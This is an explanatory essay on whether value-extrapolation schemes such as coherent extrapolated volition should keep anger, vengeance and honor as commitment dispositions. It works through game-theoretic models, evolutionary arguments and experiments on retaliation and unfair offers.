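# Anger, Vengeance and Honor in Value Extrapolation: Keep or Discard Commitments That Look Irrational but Pay

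## The question and the game behind it

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want under better conditions, such as if they knew more and thought more carefully. It matters in AI safety because some researchers would have a powerful AI act on the result, not just on what people ask for. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would act on the wishes humanity would share after such an extrapolation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known, so in one good sense he wants box B.

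Anger, vengefulness and a sense of honor are harder to deal with than a mistake about boxes. They drive people to accept losses that bring no later gain, so they look like something better reasoning would remove. But other people notice these traits and adjust to them, often in ways that benefit whoever has them. The traits can work as commitment dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to carry out a threat or keep a promise even when doing so is no longer beneficial. Should value extrapolation keep such dispositions or discard them?

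### A man whom thieves avoid

Suppose a man would ruin himself to punish a modest theft, spending his savings and neglecting his work for a year. Everybody in the district knows this, so thieves rob his neighbors instead, and so far he has never had to carry out the punishment.

Suppose an idealized version of this man knows all the relevant facts and has thought them over calmly. He sees a reason to give up his vengefulness, since revenge after a theft would not bring his goods back and would harm him more than the theft did. But he also sees that this trait is why nobody robs him, which gives him a reason to keep it. Extra knowledge alone therefore does not settle whether he would want to keep the trait.

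### The raider game

A small game makes the conflict precise. A raider decides whether to raid an owner. If the raid happens, the raider gains 4 and the owner loses 4. The owner then decides whether to retaliate. If he does, he loses another 2 and the raider loses 10.

| What happens | Raider ends with | Owner ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The raider stays away | 0 | 0 |
| The raider raids and the owner lets it go | +4 | −4 |
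| The raider raids and the owner retaliates | −6 | −6 |

These figures are material payoffs, which count gains and losses but leave out any satisfaction the owner might take in revenge or in defending his honor. The two sides meet only once. If the same raider were likely to come back, or others were watching, retaliation might leave the owner better off by preventing the next raid, so even an owner with no temper would have reason to retaliate.

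Game theorists solve a game like this from the last move backwards. Once a raid has happened, the owner chooses between −4 and −6. If he cares only about material payoffs, he lets it go. The raider can work this out in advance, so he compares +4 with 0 and raids, leaving the owner with −4.

If the owner instead has a fixed tendency to retaliate and the raider knows it, the raider compares −6 with 0 and stays away. The owner finishes at 0, which is 4 more than the calculating owner gets, and never has to retaliate.

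A raider can be deterred without being certain that the owner will retaliate. If the raider thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*, a raid is worth 4 − 10*p* on average, which is negative when *p* is above 0.4. Deterrence therefore depends on what the raider believes. An owner who would certainly retaliate, but whom raiders expect to give in, suffers the raid, loses more by retaliating, and ends at −6, while a bluffer whom raiders wrongly fear ends at 0. The outcome thus depends heavily on visibility, meaning how reliably others can tell which dispositions an agent has.

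A threat or promise is credible when others expect the agent to carry it out. Game theorists often use the word more narrowly, for threats that would be in the agent's interest to carry out when the time came. If both parties always act in their own interest, and each knows this about the other, the same threats are credible in both senses. But if one party has a temper and the other knows it, the other may expect a threat to be carried out even against the angry party's interest, which makes it credible only in the broader sense.

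The owner has a commitment problem. He would do better if others expected him to do something that he will have no reason to do when the time comes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes warnings from threats. If I say I will do X unless you do Y, he calls this a warning when X would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat when X would be worse for both of us. If the owner could retaliate at no cost, he would only have to warn the raider. Because retaliating costs him 2, his warning becomes a threat, and the raider has grounds to doubt it.

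### Judging the act and judging the policy

Most of the disagreement about vengeance comes from moving between two points of view. Ex post, once the raid has happened, retaliating leaves the owner 2 worse off than letting go. Ex ante, before anyone has decided to raid, a disposition to retaliate leaves him 4 better off than not having one, provided raiders can detect it and care about the consequences, because it deters the raid. If it fails to deter them, he retaliates and loses an extra 2.

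The owner assesses a policy ex ante. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might meet. "Retaliate if raided" and "never retaliate" are both policies. A policy can be excellent even though one of the acts it prescribes is bad, because the situation calling for that act may rarely arise. With threats, the policy itself helps prevent that situation.

The raider game has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In one, the raider raids and the owner never retaliates. In the other, the owner retaliates if raided and the raider stays away. The second is an equilibrium even though retaliation is a losing move, because the owner never has to retaliate. He gets 0 under either policy, so he would gain nothing by switching.

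Standard game theory nonetheless rules out the second pair because it fails subgame perfection, the requirement that every threatened step be worth taking when its time comes. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onward. In the subgame that begins just after a raid, "Retaliate" does worse than the alternative, and the second pair relies on it.

*Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, presents the same story with two people. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Under causal decision theory (CDT), in which agents choose the act with the best expected effects from now on, Alice lets it go, even though Bob would not have stolen from someone who reliably follows through. Under updateless decision theory, she follows through, because agents act on the policy that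 looked best before they made their observations.

People disagree about whether subgame perfection is a truth about rationality or merely a modelling assumption. It is a poor predictor of what people do. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, had participants at Virginia Tech play a close relative of the raider game for money. The first player could end the game with a split of $20 that favored the second player, or could grab $10 more. After a grab, the second player could accept the remainder or punish, which left both with nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that first players always grab and second players never punish. In the sessions without messages, second players punished about 30% of grabs.

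They also punished less often when it cost more. In the simplest version of the game, they punished 65% of grabs when doing so cost them $1 and 8% when it cost $5. The raider's arithmetic applies here too. When punishing cost $1, a first player could keep $9 for certain or grab for $19, so grabbing was a losing bet if the chance of punishment was above about 53%. When it cost $5, the choice was between $5 and $15, and the break-even chance was 67%. Grabbing therefore earned less on average than sharing in the first case and much more in the second, and first players did share far more often in the first, 68% of the time against 8%. Fear of punishment may not be the whole reason, since $9 and $11 is also a much fairer split than $5 and $15. But many real players do retaliate, so the calculating owner who never does is plainly a simplification.

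### The same problem with promises

Promises raise a commitment problem too, and the standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's original version, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver there is a stranger. The man offers the stranger a great reward for a lift home, but can pay only on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can see this and drives off.

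Deciding in the desert to keep his word would be in the man's interest, but Parfit argues that a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can decide to pay, then it was wrong to describe him as never self-denying. He would have got home if he had had a different character, one disposed to keep promises even at a loss.

Later writers on decision theory gave the traveler more to lose. In another LessWrong entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveler is dying of thirst, the price of the ride is $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his career reading faces. An agent who follows CDT dies because it cannot honestly say that it will pay. It foresees that once it is in town, it will reason that refusing to pay cannot put it back in the desert. The entry adds that even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces,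 a disposition to pay improves the traveler's odds of survival, which most people would consider worth $1,000.

The traveler and the owner each do better ex ante with a disposition that leaves them worse off ex post. Matthijs van Veelen treats this combination as the distinguishing feature of commitment in general in *The key to the evolution of morality*, a blog post on his work with Aslıhan Akdeniz about how human moral traits evolved. He credits the economist Robert Frank with recognizing in 1988 that emotions could provide such commitment.

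The two dispositions differ, though, in ways that affect what one would lose by giving them up. When the owner's threat works, he never has to retaliate and so loses nothing, whereas the traveler has to keep his promise at a loss to himself every time it works. The dispositions also affect the other party differently. The driver is glad to meet a traveler who keeps his word, since both gain from the trip. The raider would much rather meet an owner who doesn't retaliate, because the owner gets his 4 at the raider's expense. The owner in this game is defending his own goods, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. Parfit points out that someone who always fulfils his threats could use this to demand the largest share of any joint profit, or even to enslave people.

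### Three senses of "irrational"

People call the vengeful owner irrational, and they may mean any of three things by it.

They may mean that when he acts, he can see that the act will leave him worse off. What Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory uses "irrational" in this sense, applying it to any act by which the agent expects to lose. The raider game is set up so that retaliation is irrational in this sense.

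They may mean that his act is unreasoned, that he flies into a rage and strikes without weighing anything. This is a claim about what produces the act, and it is independent of how much he loses by it. An owner who decided years ago to retaliate could do so coldly and lose the same 2. A person can also have good reason to make himself irrational. Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber's best course is to flee. Everything the man does under the drug is irrational, but taking it was the most sensible thing he could have done. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality".

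Or they may mean that the owner would disown the trait on reflection. Yudkowsky's example is Fred again, who has now decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense.

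Value extrapolation depends on whether people would disown a trait, and neither of the other charges proves that they would. Kate, a writer in Parfit's book, cares so much about the quality of her books that she regularly works herself into exhaustion and depression. She believes that this is bad for her and, by her own theory of rationality, irrational. But if she cared less, she would find her work boring, which would be worse. She therefore stands by her desire, even though the overwork it causes is costly ex post. The vengeful owner may be like Kate or like Fred, and we cannot tell which from the 2 he loses by retaliating.

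### Four answers

The designer of an extrapolation procedure can handle the owner in four ways. Each leads the executor, the human or AI agent that acts on the extrapolated values, to behave differently.

The designer can discard the disposition as a defect of temper or reasoning. The executor then retaliates only when doing so is worthwhile at that moment, and if raiders can tell, the owner's payoff returns to −4.

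Another option is to keep vengefulness or honor as a value, something the man cares about for its own sake, as he cares about his children. On this view, he gives up 2 to retaliate and gets something he wants. The same reasoning would also justify keeping a taste for cruelty, if he has one and would stand by it.

Alternatively, the designer can remove the feeling and preserve its deterrent effect by other means. The man no longer hates thieves, but a binding contract or a different decision rule leads raiders to expect the same response as before. This works only if the substitute is as visible to raiders as his temper was, and as hard to override after a raid.

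The last option is to let the extrapolated people decide. Yudkowsky leans toward this in his text, since his procedure is to ask whether Fred wants a desire included before counting it. The designer then doesn't have to choose, but somebody still has to decide when to consult the owner's idealized self. Before any raid, that self has 4 to gain from the disposition, but just after a raid, in a game he will play only once, he has nothing left to gain from it and 2 to lose.

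## How anger, vengeance and honor make threats and promises credible

Anyone can announce that he will retaliate, so an announcement alone does little to deter raiders. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can make a threat or promise believable through self-binding, which means giving up the freedom to back out of it.

Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, gives the example of a car buyer who makes his threat to walk away credible. The car is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants to pay $16,000. He makes a public, enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the car is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. The dealer can see this, and does best to accept $16,000 as long as it leaves him a profit. Promises work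 the same way. The right to be sued is valuable to a company because it lets lenders enforce the company's promise to repay, which makes them willing to lend.

A binding commitment works only if the other side knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, and nobody can switch it off. The machine would deter attacks if other countries knew about it, but the Soviets were waiting until the following Monday to announce it.

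Schelling noticed that a state of mind can make a threat credible, just as a bet can. He wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself unless someone gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, credit Schelling with inventing a theory of the emotions by accident. Other economists, chiefly Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, later developed the theory.

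Nobody chooses to have a temper the way the car buyer chose his bet. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, therefore don't count emotions as commitment devices. They keep that term for actions that someone takes to make a commitment hold. Otherwise, they argue, one has to split the person into a strategist and a second self whose feelings the strategist uses. On the commitment theory of emotion, natural selection or upbringing created the commitment. The angry man just wants the raider to suffer, and he may not know how his anger benefits him. Reed and DeScioli compare this to disgust, which kept people away from germs long before anyone knew that germs existed.

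### From the raid to the reprisal

Anger makes a threat credible because it leads a person to respond to a provocation even at a cost to himself. The provocation makes him angry, and the anger changes what he wants or can control. This deters an opponent only if the opponent foresees the response.

*Frustration and Anger in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2016) gives a formula for how people respond to provocation. It defines frustration as the gap between the payoff a person expected at the outset and the best he can still get. Suppose an owner was sure that nobody would raid him. He expected 0, and after the raid the best he can get is −4, so his frustration is 4. In the simplest version of the model, each unit the raider loses is now worth 4θ to the owner, where θ (theta) measures how strongly frustration affects him. Retaliating takes 10 from the raider and lowers the owner's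 own payoff by 2, so he will want to retaliate if 40θ is more than 2, or θ is above 0.05.

The owner's material payoffs haven't changed, but he now prefers an outcome where both he and the raider get −6 to one where he gets −4 and the raider gets +4. A raider who knows this will not raid him.

Under the formula, an owner who was certain that the raid was coming and planned to put up with it feels no frustration, because he expected −4 all along. He therefore doesn't retaliate. Similarly, in a bargaining game analyzed by Battigalli and colleagues, a player resigned to a poor offer is less inclined to punish it. Anger of this kind would deter least where raids are routine. Dufwenberg and colleagues also use a model of belief-dependent anger to argue that a spoken threat can create a real commitment, plausibly because someone who expects a threat to work is more frustrated when the other side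 ignores it.

If anger changes what our owner wants, he will accept only a limited loss to get revenge. With θ at 0.1, that limit is 4, so he would retaliate if it meant losing 2 but not if it meant losing 5. If anger made him lose control, there would be no such limit. Pinker stresses this second version, in which anger deters if it is uncontrollable and operates regardless of the avenger's losses. The evidence already described fits the limited version better, since players at Virginia Tech punished far less often when punishing cost them more. On that version, anger would do less to make an owner's threats credible if he could retaliate only by ruining himself.

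### Who has the last word

Hirshleifer generalized the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). In his model, a self-interested player moves first and an emotional player moves last. The outcome depends on the second player's reaction function, which gives his response to each possible first move. If he cares only about his own material payoff, the function is flat, meaning that he keeps what he has however well or badly the first player treated him. Anger and gratitude give it a slope, so that he punishes bad treatment and rewards good treatment. The first player takes this into account out of self-interest.

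The slope has to be steep enough, as a variant of the raider game shows. Suppose the raider can take any amount *t* up to 4. The owner responds by inflicting a loss of *k* times *t* on the raider and loses a fifth as much himself, as in the original game. The raider ends with *t*(1 − *k*). If *k* is below 1, the raider still does best to take all 4, and anger only adds to the owner's losses. If *k* is above 1, each unit the raider takes leaves him worse off, so he takes nothing. In the original game, *k* is 2.5.

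Gratitude works through the same function in the other direction. Suppose a driver loses 1 by giving a lift to a traveler stranded in the desert, and the traveler gains 10 and will gratefully hand over a share *g* of that gain. The driver gains by stopping if 10*g* is more than 1. A traveler known to hand over a fifth gets the lift and keeps 8, while one known to be ungrateful stays in the desert.

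*The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) distinguishes the passions, which are responses to what others do, from the affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will toward particular people. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, within limits. A selfish child may work to raise the whole family's income if a loving parent will share it out afterwards. Hirshleifer's example of failure is *King Lear*, in which Lear gives his daughters the kingdom first and then relies on their love, when he has nothing left to reward or punish them with.

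Hirshleifer also sets a strict test for any emotion said to have survived because of its material benefits. The emotional player must end up with a higher material payoff, not counting any satisfaction he gets from his actions. Hirshleifer applies the test to a player who follows what he calls the Silver Rule, a relative of Tit for Tat, the strategy of answering like with like. Against rational, selfish opponents, this player loses out unless he has a good enough chance of recognizing them as such.

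### Frank's honest partners

Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) added psychology and a theory of signals. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) summarizes his argument that anger makes people punish a cheat when someone calculating coolly would let it go, and guilt stops them from cheating when such a person would cheat. Frank thinks these feelings matter most to people who discount the future heavily. They may know that a reputation for honesty would benefit them in ten years and still be tempted to take the money today, but guilt would make them suffer today as well.

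Frank's theory doesn't predict that everyone will be honest. A made-up example shows why. Suppose two people can start a venture together. Two honest partners get 4 each, and two cheats get 2 each. If a cheat teams up with an honest person, the cheat gets 6 and the honest partner gets 0. Anyone can pay 1 to find out for certain whether a possible partner is honest.

An honest person who checks potential partners ends up with a payoff of 3. One who doesn't check gets, on average, 4 multiplied by the fraction of the population that is honest. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while that fraction is below three quarters. Below that level, honest people check and pair up with each other for 3 each, while cheats are left with other cheats and get 2, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks and cheats get 2 more than honest people, so cheating spreads until the population settles at three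 honest people for every cheat.

Collins admires the book but thinks Frank underrates ordinary calculation. People adjust to the chance of being caught, and many keep their word because others will find out if they don't. Where calculation is enough to explain what people do, there is no need to bring in emotion. The commitment theory is most useful for cases that calculation can't explain, such as a meeting with a stranger whom one will never see again.

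### Anger, vengeance and honor apart

The three traits commit people in different ways, so an opponent can evade them in different ways. Anger comes quickly and fades. If the owner's rage lasts a week but he needs a month to find a raider who fled on a fast horse, his anger does little to deter the raid.

Vengeance is a lasting aim. The avenger may be calm, and he will spend months on preparations that an angry man wouldn't have the patience for. Pinker describes relatives of murder victims all over the world who think day and night about the moment when they might take a life for a life. A raider can't wait for this desire to pass, and he can't easily buy off an avenger who wants him to suffer.

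Honor ties a person's standing to a public code. Pinker defines it as "the desire to publicly avenge even minor trespasses and insults". He explains it as advertising for vengeance, because a willingness to take revenge deters only people who know about it. That would explain why men of honor fight over trifles. A fight over a seat in a tavern can show everyone in the district what would happen to a raider. Pinker finds such codes among people who can't rely on the law, such as herders, street gangs and the pioneers of the American West.

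Honor also changes the payoffs of keeping or breaking a commitment. Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, in which a person values the act for its own sake, from objective commitment, in which he has set things up so that backing out would bring external penalties. They describe one suicide bomber who acts out of outrage and wounded honor, and another who has already recorded a farewell video and would face ostracism if he backed out. They think the second is more reliable. A man in a community with a code of honor often has both kinds of commitment.

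Suppose that neighbors stop trading with an owner who lets a raid pass, and that this lowers his payoff by 3. Letting the raid pass now leaves him at −7 and retaliating leaves him at −6, so he would retaliate even if he felt nothing. His threat is therefore credible in the game theorist's narrow sense as well as the everyday one, but he now depends on his neighbors. If they stop caring about the code, or never learn of the raid, letting it pass leaves him at −4 and retaliating at −6, and only his own feelings could move him to retaliate.

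Honor also makes a person's own promises credible, which his anger and desire for vengeance do not. Pinker argues that if everyone knows a car buyer could not bear the shame of going back on his word, declaring that $16,000 is his limit works as well as the bet. A traveler who would lose more than $1,000 worth of standing by cheating his driver can honestly say in the desert that he will pay. Someone who discards honor as a relic of feuding would lose this ability to make credible promises as well as the feuds.

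### How visible the temper must be

All of this assumes that other people can tell what someone is like, and the raider game can show how reliably they must do so. Suppose raiders read an owner correctly with probability *q*. When they can't read him, they assume he is a typical owner and raid, because fewer than 40% of owners retaliate.

The calculating owner, who never retaliates, expects −4 whether or not raiders read him correctly. A retaliator gets 0 if raiders read him correctly, which happens with probability *q*, and −6 if they don't, so he expects −6(1 − *q*).

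| Chance that raiders read the owner correctly | Retaliator expects | Calculator expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 |
| 1/3 | −4 | −4 |
| 2/3 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 |

The temper benefits the owner only if *q* is above 1/3. More generally, if he loses *L* in a raid and a further *c* by retaliating, the threshold is *c*/(*L* + *c*). Someone who would give up 12 to avenge a loss of 4 needs raiders to read him correctly more than three times in four.

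Some raiders are undeterrable opponents, who attack whether or not retaliation is certain. They may be desperate, drunk or indifferent to the consequences. If they make up a share *u* of all raiders, the condition becomes *q*(1 − *u*) > 1/3. When half of raiders are undeterrable, *q* must be above 2/3 for the owner's temper to benefit him. When two thirds or more are, his temper cannot benefit him, however visible it is.

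Once more than 40% of owners retaliate, raiders stay away from anyone they can't read. If every raider can be deterred, retaliators then get 0 and calculators get −4*q*, so even a little visibility favors vengefulness. A calculator whom raiders can't read is as safe as his vengeful neighbors, but only because so many of them retaliate. Vengefulness is therefore much harder to establish than to maintain.

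### What evolution does with visible and hidden preferences

Some economists have turned this kind of reasoning into theorems using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. People in these models choose whatever they like best, but their material payoffs determine how fast their type spreads. For example, a person who enjoys revenge will take it, and economists can then work out from the payoffs whether people like him become more common.

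*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, working paper 2002, journal version 2007) gives the most general positive result. In its model, each player maximizes his material payoff plus some distortion, such as spite, altruism or concern for status. If players can observe one another's preferences, then in almost every game, some amount of almost any kind of distortion raises a player's material payoff. A population therefore never settles on people who care only about material payoff.

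The proof considers two ways a small distortion affects a player's payoff, directly through his own behavior and indirectly through his opponent's. He was already doing the best he could for himself, so a tiny change in his own behavior barely lowers his payoff, just as a small step from the top of a hill loses almost no height. The effect of his opponent's reaction need not be negligible, and in almost every game it isn't. The distortion has to be in the right direction to help him, because in a game where a little altruism would raise his payoff, a little spite would lower it.

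Their worked example concerns overconfidence. Player *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ and receives a payoff of *x*ᵢ(*α* − *bx*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), where *α* is the basic return to effort and *b* measures how much the other player's effort *x*ⱼ reduces it. Overconfident players overestimate the return to their own effort by an amount *τ*. If *b* is positive, a rival who sees that a player is overconfident puts in less effort, which benefits the overconfident player. The population settles at *τ* = *b*²*α*/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²), which is about 0.53 when *α* is 10 and *b* is 0.5. This falls to about 0.26 if players can observe each other in only half of their encounters, and to zero if they never can.

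With these figures, two unbiased players would get 16 each, while two players with the bias that evolution favors get about 15.5 each. Each still gains by being overconfident, given the other's bias. A trait can therefore spread because it benefits whoever has it, even though everyone would be better off if no one had it.

The theorem doesn't cover the raider game, because the proof needs choices that people can adjust by small amounts, with a best choice somewhere in the middle, and a raider either raids or doesn't. In the variant with a reaction function, the owner spends more and more on retaliation as *k* rises from 0 toward 1, but the raider still takes everything. Anger benefits the owner only when *k* exceeds 1. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh 2003) calls this the threshold problem: a slight taste for vengeance makes people worse off, so it is hard to explain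 how a strong one evolved.

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, contains the central result on hidden preferences. If nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, so people behave as though they cared only about those payoffs, whatever they feel. If everybody can observe everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. This doesn't contradict the example from Heifetz and colleagues, in which overconfident players all lose by their bias, because that example allows just one kind of bias. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allow every possible preference, including a preference for cooperating only with one's own kind, which can invade an inefficient population.

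Vengeance can survive in the raider game even when tempers are completely hidden, because "retaliate if raided" and "stay away" form a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. While nobody raids, selection doesn't act against a temper. Eventually, though, a raider who can't be deterred appears. A calculator then loses 4 and a retaliator loses 6, so hidden tempers become rarer over many generations. When their share falls below 40%, raiders come back.

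### Fakes

If a visible temper is an advantage, a convincing imitation should be a bigger one. A faker who looks vengeful deters most raiders, and when one comes anyway, he avoids the losses that retaliating would bring. Friedman and Singh call this the mimicry problem.

An angry face can deter raiders even when most of the owners who show it are faking. In the raider game, raiders stay away as long as at least 40% of angry-looking owners would really take revenge. But if faking has no disadvantage, fakers keep becoming more common relative to avengers, and eventually an angry face no longer deters raiders.

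Heifetz and colleagues also let their overconfident players display more confidence than they have, but players lose more payoff the more they exaggerate. With *α* at 10 and *b* at 0.5 as before, and the parameter for this loss set at 1, real overconfidence settles at about 0.42 and displayed overconfidence at 0.53. If the same exaggeration loses players a tenth as much, displayed overconfidence stays at 0.53 but real overconfidence falls to 0.15.

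Frank, as Heifetz and colleagues report, argues that emotions are hard to fake because blushing, tense muscles and quick breathing come from automatic reactions that also prepare the body for danger. Someone who could control these reactions at will would lie better but respond more slowly to a predator. Pinker similarly suggests that natural selection may have tied each emotion to systems nobody controls voluntarily, such as heartbeat and sweating, and made the connection visible. Once some people showed their feelings honestly, everyone else had to follow, because a permanent poker face suggests that a person has something to hide. Pinker admits that this theory is unproven.

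Collins doubts that emotional signals are hard to fake. He notes that psychopaths often seem trustworthy, and argues that if cheats fail because people eventually find them out, then reputation explains what Frank attributes to emotional signals. In Reed and DeScioli's own experiment on threats, an actress posed the angry expression that won better offers.

However, even a small loss from faking anger may be enough to make real anger the better policy. Suppose every raider believes an angry face, but a share *u* of raiders is undeterrable. A real avenger expects to lose 6*u* per encounter, and a faker expects to lose 4*u* plus whatever he loses by faking. The faker comes out ahead only if he loses less than 2*u* by faking. When one raider in ten is undeterrable, real anger is better if faking loses him more than 0.2 per encounter, which is a twentieth of what a raid takes. The gain from faking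 grows with *u*, because a real avenger has to retaliate more often when more raiders are undeterrable.

Friedman and Singh look for the answer in small groups, whose members know one another and enforce shared norms about how vengeful to be. The vengefulness is then useful in dealings with outsiders. In *Equilibrium vengeance* (2009), they turn to large groups, where people meet at random and read each other imperfectly. They find two possible long-run outcomes. In one, only non-vengeful people survive and nobody gains from cooperation. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist and both gain. The model doesn't guarantee that a population will reach the better outcome.

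### Does the game theory make sense?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004) make a more basic objection in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, that Frank's theory is incoherent. They argue that Frank has people cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. This commits him, they say, to a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", in which rational agents forgo such gains. They agree with the economist Ken Binmore that no consistent mathematics can describe such games.

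The raider game illustrates the reasoning behind this kind of criticism. Game theorists usually define payoffs to include everything a player cares about. If the owner's payoffs include his anger, retaliating is his best move, and he is playing a different game that has no commitment problem. If his anger is outside the payoffs, he is choosing an option he likes less, which the theory does not allow. Either way, nobody has shown how an emotion lets a rational player commit himself.

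This is a fair complaint about loose wording, but it doesn't undermine the mechanism. The figures in the raider game deliberately leave out the owner's anger. Heifetz and colleagues distinguish what players maximize from what they materially receive, and their mathematics is consistent. The angry owner makes the move that is best for him when his anger is counted, and he gains materially because raiders know that he counts it.

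Ross and Dumouchel think Frank found something real. They treat emotions as social signals whose meaning depends on shared conventions, rather than as inner states. The signals settle which of several games the parties are in. On this view, emotions can support commitment in assurance games, where each side wants to cooperate if the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. If Ross and Dumouchel are right about conventions, a temper would deter raiders who grew up with the same code but might mean nothing to a stranger. However, anger doesn't seem purely conventional, because children blind from birth make normal angry faces, which they can't have copied from anyone.

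### Anger as bargaining

That finding about blind children appears in *The grammar of anger* (2017), by Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. The paper argues for a rival account, in which anger evolved to bargain for better treatment.

Their central concept is the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare when their interests conflict. If my ratio toward you is 1/2, I would make you lose 2 to gain 1 for myself, but I would not make you lose 9 to gain 4. The raider takes 4 from the owner to gain 4, so he must give the owner's welfare less weight than his own. On this theory, people become angry when someone's behavior reveals a lower ratio than they feel entitled to. Their anger then leads them to press the offender to raise it by threatening to do harm or to withdraw help.

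Sell and colleagues tested the theory in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Participants read or heard about one person harming another and judged how angry the victim would be. In all six cultures, participants expected more anger when the harm was large, when the offender gained little from it, and when he knew whom he was harming.

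This account and the commitment theory differ most clearly in how the offender's gain should affect anger. A well-designed deterrent should be strongest when the temptation is greatest. If a raid were worth 9 to the raider instead of 4, deterring him would take a 90% chance of retaliation instead of 40%. But participants expected less anger when the offender gained more. That makes sense if people get angry about how little the offender cares for them, since a person who harms me for a trivial gain must care very little. These were judgments about stories, and people may react differently when a raider has taken their own cattle.

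Apologies also fit poorly with the commitment theory. A sincere apology usually ends anger, even when the offender offers no compensation. If the owner's anger worked this way, a raider could take his 4, apologize, and keep it. Such anger would be useless for deterring strangers, but it makes sense between people who will meet again, because a change in the offender's attitude is worth more than another fight.

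The bargaining theory still needs commitment to explain why some threats are credible. An angry person implicitly threatens to make the other person suffer unless he is treated better. If the other person ignores him, he has to decide whether punishing them is worth the effort and risk. It may be worth it among neighbors, because it affects how they treat him later. He has no such reason to punish a passing stranger, so the theory must still explain why the stranger would believe his threat.

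The bargaining theory may well be right about everyday anger, which starts quickly and is readily settled by an apology. It is much less convincing about vengeance, because a man who hunts a raider for years and refuses both apology and repayment is no longer negotiating. The commitment theory better explains how vengefulness could have benefited the people who had it.

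## What experiments and history show about their effects

According to the commitment theory, some people will retaliate even when they have nothing left to gain, and their opponents notice this and treat them better because of it. Experimenters can test both claims, though most of the tests involve students and small sums of money. The evidence on honor also includes homicide records, feuds and wars.

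### Punishment that cannot deter

Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if he rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, but responders often reject offers of about a fifth of the total.

Responders in the ultimatum game may reject an unfair offer to punish the proposer, to make the two payoffs equal, or to teach the proposer a lesson. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, removed these reasons by using an impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gives up his own share while the proposer keeps his. In a private version, the proposer never learns of the rejection. Between 30% and 40% of responders still rejected unfair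 offers, at similar rates in both versions, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game, even though rejecting made the split more unequal. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences, and that over time this gives them a reputation for behaving consistently.

More recent work found far less of this. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), 156 students in Utrecht each played 48 games, half of them as proposers and half as responders. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep 80% for themselves. They didn't know whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game, so they had no reason to be greedier in one than in the other, and they heard nothing about rejections until they learned their total points at the end. Responders rejected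 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Yamagishi and colleagues had attributed an earlier finding of few rejections to the experimenters not using the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still saw few rejections. They suspect that preprogrammed offers distorted some earlier results, because responders may have doubted that their decision affected a real person's payoff. Other experiments fall between the two. In *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, the rate of private rejection was clearly above zero but lower than the rate in public. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also reports more rejections when they reduced the proposer's payoff than when they didn't. It seems safe to conclude that some people will reject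 an insulting offer when only they lose by it, but estimates range from about one offer in fifteen to more than one responder in three.

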